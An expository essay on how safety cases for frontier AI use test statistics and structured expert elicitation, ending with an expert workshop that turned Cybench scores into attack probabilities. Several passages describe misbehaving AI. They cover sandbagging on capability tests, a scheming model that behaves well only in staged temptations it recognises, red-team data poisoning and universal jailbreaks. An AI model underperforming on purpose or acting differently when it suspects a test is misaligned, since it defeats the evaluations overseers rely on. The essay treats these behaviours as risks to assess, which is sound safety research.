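# Expert elicitation in place of sample-based statistics in frontier AI safety case sketches

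## Safety case sketches and what test statistics can support

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write safety cases to obtain a licence. Researchers are now working out what a safety case should look like for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Some of the claims in such an argument can rest on testing, in which the developer runs the model many times, counts the failures and computes a limit on the failure rate. But no number of test runs can give the probability that a criminal group will do serious damage next year with a model's help, and a safety case about misuse needs some estimate of that probability. To get one, several groups of researchers have turned to expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities,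 with their uncertainty, from people who know the subject.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry introduced the safety case in 1965. Before that, showing that a plant was safe mostly meant showing that it followed the design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because rules gave companies little reason to examine their systems as a whole. With a safety case, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

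Buhl and colleagues list four components of a safety case: an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope, which sets out the conditions under which the case holds. The objective can be numerical, as in their sample case, where the system must have a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and that critics say safety cases give a false sense of assurance.

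### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most frontier AI safety case work borrows a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence, which Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A claim is a statement about the world, and the top claim is broad, for instance that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. An argument either breaks a claim into narrower ones or replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to check. The process stops at leaf claims, which are specific enough to rest directly on evidence. Many steps also depend on a side-claim that justifies the step, for example that a test is representative of real use.

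In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a safety case fragment with invented details to support the claim that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. They split this into claims about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. Even if all three are true, the total stays within seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the last one ends, so they add this condition as a side-claim. The leaf claim about the shutdown rests on a successful test of the emergency protocol and a further side-claim that the test resembled real conditions.

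They set a defeater against that side-claim, meaning a stated reason why a claim might not follow from the evidence offered for it. Here the defeater is evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. Barrett and colleagues distinguish defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a doubt about the quality of the evidence, for example because a test was sloppy. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, however good, does not bear on the claim, for example because a flawless test measured the wrong thing.

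The overall strategy of a case depends on what the developer thinks the model can do. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, supplied the categories that later work uses. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm even with no safeguards in place. In a safeguards argument, which they call control, the developer accepts that the system may have the ability and claims that protective measures prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause the harm but will reliably not do so. (They add deference to credible AI advisors, for much more powerful systems.)

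Inability arguments came first because they are the simplest and because developers already made them implicitly whenever they published capability tests to justify a release. These arguments weaken as models become more capable. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, since small doubts about the tests and the threshold then start to matter.

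### Why most of the published work is sketches

A safety case sketch is a published outline of a safety case for a hypothetical or simplified system. Researchers write sketches to develop the method rather than to approve a deployment, partly because they want to be ready early. In August 2024, the AI Security Institute announced a programme of sketches for "more advanced models than exist today".

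The other part is that nobody knew how to write a complete safety case. Goemans and colleagues judged in 2024 that a case covering every risk across a frontier model's life did not seem feasible. Buhl and colleagues explain that people use these models for an open-ended range of tasks, so no team can go through every risk scenario, and that the models' inner workings are poorly understood. Experts also disagree about how much assurance existing techniques provide. A full case would need other kinds of evidence too, such as on a developer's safety culture and staff training. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described the approaches as nascent, with little guidance on how to use the results of a risk analysis in a safety case.

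Developers have published a few documents about real models. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clarity, but reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. The case did not define "severe harm" and lacked side-claims that its argument needed.

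Anthropic's attempt at a safety case covered models already in public use. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report covering nine pathways to catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) conclude that the risk is "very low, but not fully negligible". Because this conclusion is not expressed as a number, readers would have to supply their own to compare it with a threshold like one in ten million per year.

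Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think frontier AI work has adopted the term "safety case" but dropped much of the practice. They point out that in aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. The AI sketches mostly justify a finished model at release, on the grounds that its developer looked for problems and found none. If that criticism is right, these arguments depend heavily on test results, so it matters how strong a conclusion those results can support.

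### What a clean test record supports

A developer that runs a model on 3,000 tasks and sees no failure can state a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate per task. If the chance of failure on each task were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tasks would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and any higher failure rate would make that result less likely.

For n trials the bound is roughly 3/n, so statisticians call it the rule of three. Drug safety specialists apply it to side effects that no participant in a clinical trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Mechanical and electrical engineers call the same reasoning zero-failure testing.

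The bound applies to each trial, so a model that handles a million such tasks could fail a thousand times without contradicting it.

It also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 tasks are really thirty tasks, each reworded a hundred times, the developer may have learned little more than it would have from thirty tasks. In the simple version, set out in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), every run must also have the same chance of failing.

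The trials must also come from the conditions of use. Software engineers use an operational profile for this, a description of how often each kind of demand arises in service. The model in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) draws its test demands at random from such a profile. Nobody has a complete profile for a general-purpose chatbot, and it would change with every new group of users.

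Finally, someone must be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. The same question applies to a language model whose wrong answers look right. It matters even more in a dangerous-capability test, where a "failure" means the model succeeds at something dangerous. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, will show no failures however capable it is.

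In a safety case, these assumptions become side-claims. The calculation cannot support them, because 3,000 trials without a failure give the same result whether or not the assumptions hold.

### Four situations without a bound

For some claims, no suitable sample exists, which is a more serious problem than a doubtful assumption. This happens when the event has never occurred, the harm depends on human adversaries, the test is only a proxy for the harm, or the claim concerns the future. Many claims in the sketches meet more than one of these conditions.

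The invented fragment by Barrett and colleagues includes the claim that a novel cyberattack carried out with AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm over seven days. The supporting evidence is that no novel attack has cost that much in the seven days after its detection. Past attacks cannot serve as trials in a zero-failure test of this claim, because the attackers did not have the AI system. The relevant n is therefore zero. Waiting for a longer record is also impractical. To support the one-in-ten-million objective in the sample case by Buhl and colleagues, a developer would need about thirty million years of operation without a disaster.

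Adversaries create another sampling problem. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sketches a case for an AI assistant whose safeguards include refusal training, filters and account bans. The developer pays a red team to try to get around the safeguards and measure how much effort this takes. One claim in the case is that its members are, on average, more competent than the novices who would attempt misuse in reality, and have competitive resources and good incentives. The red team's results cannot establish this, because they contain no information about those novices.

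Attackers also don't choose their requests at random from a fixed distribution. They search for a failure, and once they find one, they can repeat and share it. A model might refuse 3,000 harmful requests in a row and still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak, a method of rewording any request so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for random requests would be correct for that model but nearly useless to its developer.

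Proxies are the most common case. Goemans and colleagues consider the claim that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Nobody will test this on a working power grid, so their template relies on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Repeated runs can give a reasonable bound on how often the model solves the exercises, but to apply that result to a power grid, the developer also needs a side-claim that the exercises are a good predictor of real attacks.

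That side-claim must cover what Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, call the inference gap. This is the distance between what a test measures and the real-world event that the safety case is about. More trials tighten the bound on the test result but do not narrow the gap, and in their view building more capture-the-flag exercises will not help. They recommend tests that resemble the harm more closely, such as uplift studies, in which researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Such tests should narrow the gap but probably cannot close it, because volunteers in a study do not have a criminal's motives and the study has to stop short of the crime.

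The safeguards sketch by Clymer and colleagues also claims that the evaluations put a conservative bound on the level of risk one month ahead. They chose a month as a stand-in for the time a developer needs to notice a rising risk and correct it. A sample taken today covers only the current model and the tools and evasion tricks found so far, so it leaves out any that people discover during that month.

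Buhl and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by adding a margin to their sample case for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once improvement exceeds the margin, the developer must write a new case. The size of the margin is a forecast, and it can be a poor one when the developer is trying to change the quantity being forecast. The reviewers of the Gemini case noticed that the case depends on the model's limited situational awareness (its knowledge of itself and its circumstances), even though more of that awareness would make the product more useful.

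### Asking experts

For decades, other high-hazard industries have usually handled gaps of this kind by asking experts in a structured way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. Murray and colleagues cite this precedent in arguing that early attempts to quantify AI risk must rely heavily on elicitation, because so many of the risks have no history. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses elicitation to connect test results to harm. Experts look at what a model can do and estimate what that implies for each quantity in a chain of events leading to damage.

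There is less agreement on how the resulting numbers should enter a safety case. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a safety case should take probabilities from a separate risk model as evidence, not generate them itself. This is consistent with Buhl and colleagues, who treat expert judgement as one type of evidence alongside tests and proofs. An elicited probability can then support a leaf claim directly, or support a side-claim by quantifying how far a proxy can be trusted.

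Jackson and colleagues find expert elicitation in use in fields ranging from nuclear safety to terrorism studies. It takes time and money, experts are prone to the usual mental biases, and the sessions typically need an experienced facilitator. It also still requires data. Experts struggle to give informed judgements, they write, without evaluations or real incidents to calibrate against. Experts are most likely to lack this data for the unprecedented events on which a developer would want to consult them.

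## What a judged probability in a safety case means

An expert who puts the chance of an event at 20% is stating a degree of belief. One way to interpret the number is that the expert thinks the event is as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 20 red balls and 80 white ones. The event may be a one-off, such as a blackout in a particular city next year.

A measured frequency is the number of times something happened divided by the number of trials, so two people who go through the same test log should get the same frequency. An elicited probability is an expert's degree of belief. Two experts can read the same log and honestly hold different degrees of belief, because each also draws on other knowledge. Some elicited probabilities are still better than others. For example, an expert judges badly if the events they give a 20% probability happen half the time.

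The 95% in a 95% upper bound describes the method used to compute it. If developers computed many bounds this way, no more than about 5% would fall below the true failure rate. A developer cannot conclude from 3,000 clean runs alone that there is a 95% chance the model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. To say that, someone must also judge how likely the various failure rates were before the test, and a person who knew that a near-identical model fails once in 200 tasks would judge high failure rates more likely.

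Safety engineers also use "Baconian probabilities", which are not true probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a Baconian probability of 5|8 means the engineers listed eight defeaters and resolved five. It should not be read as 62.5%, because the three unresolved defeaters may be trivial or fatal to the case.

Many risk statements contain no number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes likelihood scales that use numbers, ranges such as 1–5%, or words such as "likely". Anthropic's "very low, but not fully negligible" uses words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework 0% for fully quantitative risk tolerance. That developer's thresholds are also in words, and its "High" threshold covers capabilities that "significantly increase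 existing risk vectors for severe harm".

Intelligence analysts have found that people read words for probability very differently. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, while a State Department official had read the phrase as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. This is an anecdote about one small group, but even the people who chose the phrase differed by a factor of four in the probability they meant by it.

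### The chance inside a claim and the confidence in it

Suppose a developer claims that a model has at most a 1% chance of causing more than $1 billion of harm in a year. A reviewer studies the developer's argument and is 90% confident that the claim is true. The 1% is a limit on the probability of that harm, and the 90% is how confident the reviewer is in that limit.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that such predictions are wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% measures how reliable the forecasting is, and the forecaster could attach such a figure even to a forecast that was itself a probability. A claim can already contain both kinds of number. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, gives the example "95% confidence that the reliability is better than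 three nines", meaning 99.9%. A reviewer's confidence in that claim would be a third number.

Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of the probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument. They don't specify the function, but a simple version shows how much confidence in the argument can matter. Suppose the chance of harm is 1%, as claimed, if the argument holds, and 20% if it fails. A reviewer who is 90% confident in the argument should then put the overall chance of harm at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, nearly three times the claimed figure.

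Doubt about the argument matters more as the claim gets stricter. Suppose a safety case claims that the chance of disaster is below one in ten million per year, and a reviewer is 99% confident in the argument for that limit. If the chance of disaster would be one in a thousand per year were the argument wrong, the reviewer's 1% doubt adds one in 100,000 to the yearly risk. That is a hundred times the limit, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the safety case is wrong.

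A developer can therefore gain confidence in a claim by weakening it. Barrett and colleagues contrast a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk at all, with a claim that harm above some amount has no more than a given chance of occurring. The second claim is easier to believe because it is weaker.

Barrett and colleagues also describe three ways to include a probability in a safety case, based on work by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0. In an internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim that the argument has to justify. In an external assessment, someone examines the finished argument and judges how likely it is to be right. In an indirect assessment, the developer shows that it followed a standard that links certain engineering practices to a level of risk, as ISO 26262 does for car electronics and DO-178C does for aircraft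 software. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so only the first two are available.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer internal figures when the aim is to establish a probability, and are more guarded about external ones. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case, which should also depend on how well the case has withstood objections and on what doubts remain. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, they recommend a probability calculation as an additional tool, but still put logical soundness and the handling of objections first.

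Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative information to a single value. The one supporter had worked with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, and had found that experts could usefully supply the inputs. These opinions concern confidence in arguments, so they count against putting a number on that confidence more than against an expert's estimate of, for example, how often a given attack succeeds.

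Anyone who questions experts for a safety case has to make clear which of two quantities they want, because one can't substitute for the other. The first is a probability that belongs inside a claim, such as how likely a criminal group is to succeed with this model. The second is the expert's confidence in a side-claim, such as the claim that a test is representative of real attacks.

### How much the evidence adds

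A reviewer can be very confident in a claim for reasons that have little to do with the evidence in the case. To isolate the effect of the evidence, Barrett and colleagues use measures from Bloomfield and Rushby that compare the reviewer's belief before and after seeing it. If P(C) is the probability the reviewer gives claim C beforehand, and P(C|E) is the probability after seeing evidence E, then the Keynes measure is log(P(C|E)/P(C)) and the Eells measure is P(C|E) − P(C).

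For an invented example, let C be the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and let E be the result that it "passes" a test by failing the dangerous tasks. Assume that a model without the ability always passes. A model with the ability sometimes passes too, because the test is too hard or the testers used it badly. Bayes' rule then gives these results, with natural logarithms:

| Belief in C before the test | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Belief in C after the test | Keynes measure | Eells measure |
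|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 96% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 10% | 81% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 2.22 | 0.08 |

The reviewer in the top row ends up the most confident, at 96%, but almost none of that confidence comes from the test, because four out of five dangerous models would also have passed it. A safety case that reported only the 96% would make a weak test look strong. In the row below, a much better test raises a sceptical reviewer's confidence from 30% to 81%.

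The bottom row shows the same better test for someone who began almost certain that the model was dangerous. The evidence adds more than twice as much as it did for the sceptic by the Keynes measure, but only about a sixth as much by the Eells measure. The Keynes measure tracks the proportional change in belief and the Eells measure tracks the absolute change, so anyone calling evidence "weighty" needs to name the measure and the starting belief.

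A related formula covers a second piece of evidence. After a first result E₁, a second result E₂ multiplies belief in the claim C by P(E₂|C and E₁)/P(E₂|E₁). The gain is large when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely if the claim is also true. Barrett and colleagues apply this to monitoring new cyberattacks. A developer might search criminal chat groups and also receive alerts from companies' security centres, and the second source adds most if it picks up attacks that the first tends to miss.

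All of these formulas need probabilities as inputs. Some are trivial. If reviewers have confirmed a model's test score, the claim that the model got that score has probability 1. Others require a forecast, such as whether a company's executives would take a profitable model offline within a day of learning that its safety case had failed. Barrett and colleagues conclude that experts must supply such values, and note that Bloomfield and Rushby don't prescribe a procedure for obtaining them or a threshold at which evidence is weighty enough.

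### Where experts decide in the cyber template

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues ends in a score on capture-the-flag exercises, but the meaning of that score depends mostly on expert judgment.

Expert judgements first enter at the choice of risk models. Each risk model in the template combines a type of attacker, a method and a target, for example a technical non-expert who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Someone must judge which attacks are easiest, and whether that reasoning holds for language models, which can be good at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. To support the choice of risk models, Goemans and colleagues suggest risk modelling by authoritative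 third parties or outside validation of the developer's own. They add the defeater that even good experts could leave out some methods of attack because governments may keep them secret.

The next judgement is whether the exercises are adequate proxies for the real attack. They need suitable tasks and a pass mark that corresponds to a real difference in skill. The template defines a cybersecurity apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience, or a comparable low-level criminal, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. To set the mark, the developer needs to know how such a person and a non-expert would each score using only internet search. Goemans and colleagues would ideally find this out by experiment, but they also allow experts to estimate how well each type of attacker would do. This is expert elicitation in the ordinary sense, though they specify no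 procedure for it.

Experts then decide whether the evaluation is sufficient. The developer can let the model work alone, give it some human help, or measure how much it helps human volunteers. The template calls for expert input on which set-up a given risk model needs. Within a set-up, the testers must get the best performance they can out of the model. They also call this "elicitation", though it does not involve questioning experts. Ideally they stop only when they know of no other technique that would predictably improve performance substantially. Written records and independent review can support the decision to stop, but it remains a judgement about techniques that nobody has tried.

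Goemans and colleagues assume without support that the tasks and the pass mark are the only aspects of the proxy that need checking, and that poor technique and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons why a test would understate a model's ability. An elicited probability would be useful here because it would at least quantify the doubt. Feakins and colleagues object to another part of the template, where the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between. A reader has to work out why monitoring and an emergency plan would make that claim true.

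None of these expert judgements has a number attached in the template. Its claims are either true or false, which Goemans and colleagues call a limitation, and they suggest that later work give each claim a probability. They do count expert opinion as a type of evidence, as does *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which lists "expert-driven" evidence as a separate family.

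### The scheming and debate sketches

In a sketch about scheming, the dangerous party is the model itself. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break the risk into three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme).

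Balesni and colleagues offer the formula as a way to organise the reasoning and put no values into it. They say that a safety case need not end in a numerical risk estimate, and that current ways of producing one "would very likely be miscalibrated". The developer relies on expert judgement to list the capabilities that could lead to harm. They recommend a diverse set of experts for this, but know of no agreed procedure for making sure the list is complete.

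The numbers in their worked example are hypothetical test frequencies. A red team plays the part of a scheming model that tries to poison training data, and about 0.75% of its attacks succeed. In a separate set of 1,000 staged temptations, the model misbehaves in at most 0.1% of cases. The attack success rate can inform the last factor in the formula if the red team attacks as well as the model would. The misbehaviour rate cannot be used directly as the middle factor, because whether this particular model will scheme is a single fact about it, and a scheming model that recognised the staged situations would behave well in all of them. Experts also have to decide whether a 0.75% success rate is acceptable. In the example a judge says it is, but Balesni and colleagues give no reason.

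Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider a model that does AI research inside a company. Its developer trains it by having two copies argue over an answer while a judge rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The argument depends on two quantities: ε, the share of the model's actions that are bad, and Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. The sketch gives no value for either. As an invented example, if ε is 0.1%, a model that takes 10,000 actions in a run would take about ten bad ones, which could be enough to sabotage the research if Z is 5 but not if Z is 500. Training theory and tests might one day put an upper limit on ε, but Z comes from threat modelling, in which people think through how sabotage could work.

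The side-claim that the sketch covers all the relevant kinds of failure also rests on threat modelling with expert input. Some other claims have less support. Buhl and colleagues call one, about the main way training could go wrong, "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. They leave another claim's box blank because they do not yet know how to support it. They treat claims as true or false "for simple presentation" but say a real safety case should preferably state them as probabilities.

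### Whether the threshold should be a number

The top claim in the cyber template is that the system poses no "unacceptable" risk. Goemans and colleagues chose this wording deliberately. Laid out in steps, with the first and last premises made explicit, their argument runs as follows:

1. A numerical risk threshold is useful only if someone can reliably tell whether a system meets it.
2. At present nobody can do this for frontier AI.
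3. Test results are numbers. If a safety case sets them beside a numerical threshold, readers will think that a calculation connects the two, when in fact no such calculation exists.
4. A safety case should not appear more rigorous than it is.
5. The threshold should therefore be qualitative, even though this leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

They call this the most "intellectually honest" approach for now. The third premise is the strongest, because getting from capture-the-flag scores to the chance of an attack on a power grid depends on expert judgement, and a precise number can hide that.

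But the second premise also counts against a qualitative threshold. Somebody still has to use the same tests, with the same gaps, to decide whether the risk is unacceptable. Using a word instead of a number removes none of that uncertainty, and it makes the judgement harder to check. One reviewer may approve a system because she puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, and another because he puts it at one in a hundred and finds that tolerable, and nobody would discover that they disagree. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. A threshold of "unacceptable" does not meet that standard unless someone defines it further.

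Goemans and colleagues cite Koessler and colleagues for the second premise. Koessler and colleagues agree that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable but draw a different conclusion. They want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now, using them to inform decisions but not determine them. A company could, for instance, use a rough risk estimate to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then test for those capabilities. Koessler and colleagues also note that qualitative thresholds appear to be very uncommon in regulation. US aviation uses a quantitative one, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

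Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company that has to stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. But a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for the company to declare an estimate acceptable after seeing it.

Goemans and colleagues refuse a numerical threshold but ask for a probability on every claim, and these positions seem to be in tension. They do not strictly contradict each other, because the threshold would be a number inside the top claim, while the probabilities would express confidence in claims. But a reader who learns that a developer is 90% confident that the risk is "not unacceptable" still does not know how large a risk the developer has in mind. Labelling the number as a judgement, giving it as a range, and saying who made it and on what grounds would better address the concern about false rigour.

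### Harms with no upper limit

Feakins and colleagues raise a problem that better estimates would not solve. In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction or total loss of control, they argue, the severity appears to be infinite. Multiplying infinite severity by any probability above zero gives infinite risk, so cutting the chance of catastrophe from one in a hundred to one in a billion would not change the result.

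One can avoid this objection by capping the severity. If severity counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-ten-million chance per year that everyone dies comes to 800 expected deaths per year. Those who also count the generations that would never be born will reject the cap. Even without a cap, the objection applies only to the product of probability and severity. The one-in-ten-million objective in *Safety cases for frontier AI* limits only the probability, so a developer can compare an estimate with it directly.

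Feakins and colleagues propose as a remedy the principle behind British safety regulation, that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever is responsible for the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This improves on a bare threshold because a developer cannot stop work as soon as its estimate falls below the line. But judging whether a cost is disproportionate requires putting a value on the improvement. If the severity is infinite, any reduction in probability justifies any cost, and the original problem returns.

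The principle also usually relies on numbers. Koessler and colleagues report that many industries apply it to a middle band of risks, below the threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable. In the UK nuclear industry, they report, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. A regulator who wanted to treat a frontier model the same way would first need an estimate of which band its risk falls in.

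## How a panel turned benchmark results into probabilities

An expert's estimate depends partly on how the question is asked. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) describes an experiment in which about 180 people on training courses judged how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Half first gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, then the probability that it was above 2 million. The other half answered in the reverse order. On average, those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on both questions. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little from it.

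In a group, junior members may also defer to senior ones, and a forceful speaker can sway the result without knowing more than anyone else. In groupthink, members keep to ideas the others will accept, and the group becomes too confident in its answer. To limit these effects, researchers have designed protocols, which are fixed sets of steps for questioning a panel.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Delphi grew out of work in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In the classic version, the experts never meet. Each answers a questionnaire alone, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and each expert may then revise. After a few rounds, the organisers combine the final answers statistically. Because the answers are anonymous, seniority and persistence in argument have little influence.

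Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported ten experiments in which groups of 11 to 30 students answered almanac-style factual questions. Face-to-face discussion made the group's answer less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback usually made it more accurate. Dalkey had helped invent the method, and students guessing at known facts differ greatly from experts judging future crimes. A later review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), covered many more studies. Delphi groups did better than a plain statistical combination of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. There was no consistent evidence in the review that Delphi does better than other structured methods.

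Experts in a classic Delphi study cannot question one another. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) therefore adds a discussion between two private rounds. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

1. Each expert studies the question and answers privately. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. The best guess comes last so that it cannot anchor the range.
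2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion. The aim is to share evidence and to find out whether people understood the question in the same way. The facilitator does not seek agreement.
3. Each expert privately gives a second and final set of answers.
4. An analyst combines the final answers with a formula, usually an average.

When the question is about a quantity, experts also state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. The analyst then rescales all the ranges to a common confidence level, S, so that the group can compare them. For a best guess B, limits L and U, and a stated confidence C, the new limits are B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C. For example, a range of 10 to 40 with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence widens to about 7 to 47 at the 80% level.

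The discussion can be most useful when somebody has misread the question. In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one put it at 0.5 or lower, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the whole procedure on 14 such questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Of the 76 people who began, 58 completed both rounds and 44 changed at least one best guess. Thirty-six of those 44 became more accurate overall. The researchers saw little sign of groupthink, but people anchored on their own first answers and typically changed only three of the 13 best guesses that could later be checked. The study had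 no control group, so a second look without discussion might have helped as much. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the protocol.

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. It also starts with private judgements, which puts each expert's view on record before a dominant speaker can influence it. But the facilitator then leads the group to a single set of judgements, and software fits a probability distribution to them. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks how a "rational impartial observer" would describe the group's views. An expert can accept that description while still disagreeing with the group.

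Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compared these methods for use in healthcare. They warn that seeking consensus can hide disagreement and make the final distribution too narrow, and that the impartial observer is a safeguard only if the facilitator is experienced. SHELF's developers are more optimistic, writing on its website that an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should manage a competent elicitation. Soares and colleagues found little to no empirical evidence for choosing one protocol over another, so the case for using a structured protocol is considerably stronger than the case for any particular one.

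### The Cybench workshop

Murray and colleagues used IDEA to try to turn a test score into the kind of probability a safety case needs. In their scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems, installs malware, spreads through the network, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. They divided the attack into six steps, and the workshop dealt only with the fourth, developing and deploying the malware. In a separate study, professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI.

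The test was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, which gives a rough scale of difficulty. Murray and colleagues chose five offensive exercises that were related to malware and spread along this scale. For each one, the experts judged the crime group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest the model could solve. They were told to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had access to the model's full capabilities, through either a jailbreak or its own copy of the model.

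Murray and colleagues invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity, and eleven accepted. Two of these could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven people answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded the answers of two experts who turned out, in conversation afterwards, to have misread the question. The appendix lists answers from seven people, but two of them gave none after the second task, so the results for the three hardest tasks rest on five experts. One of the paper's co-authors was also on the panel.

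The workshop took place online and lasted two hours. The experts worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. They had 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read its description and enter a first estimate with a short reason, five to look at one another's estimates and discuss them, and two and a half to enter a final estimate.

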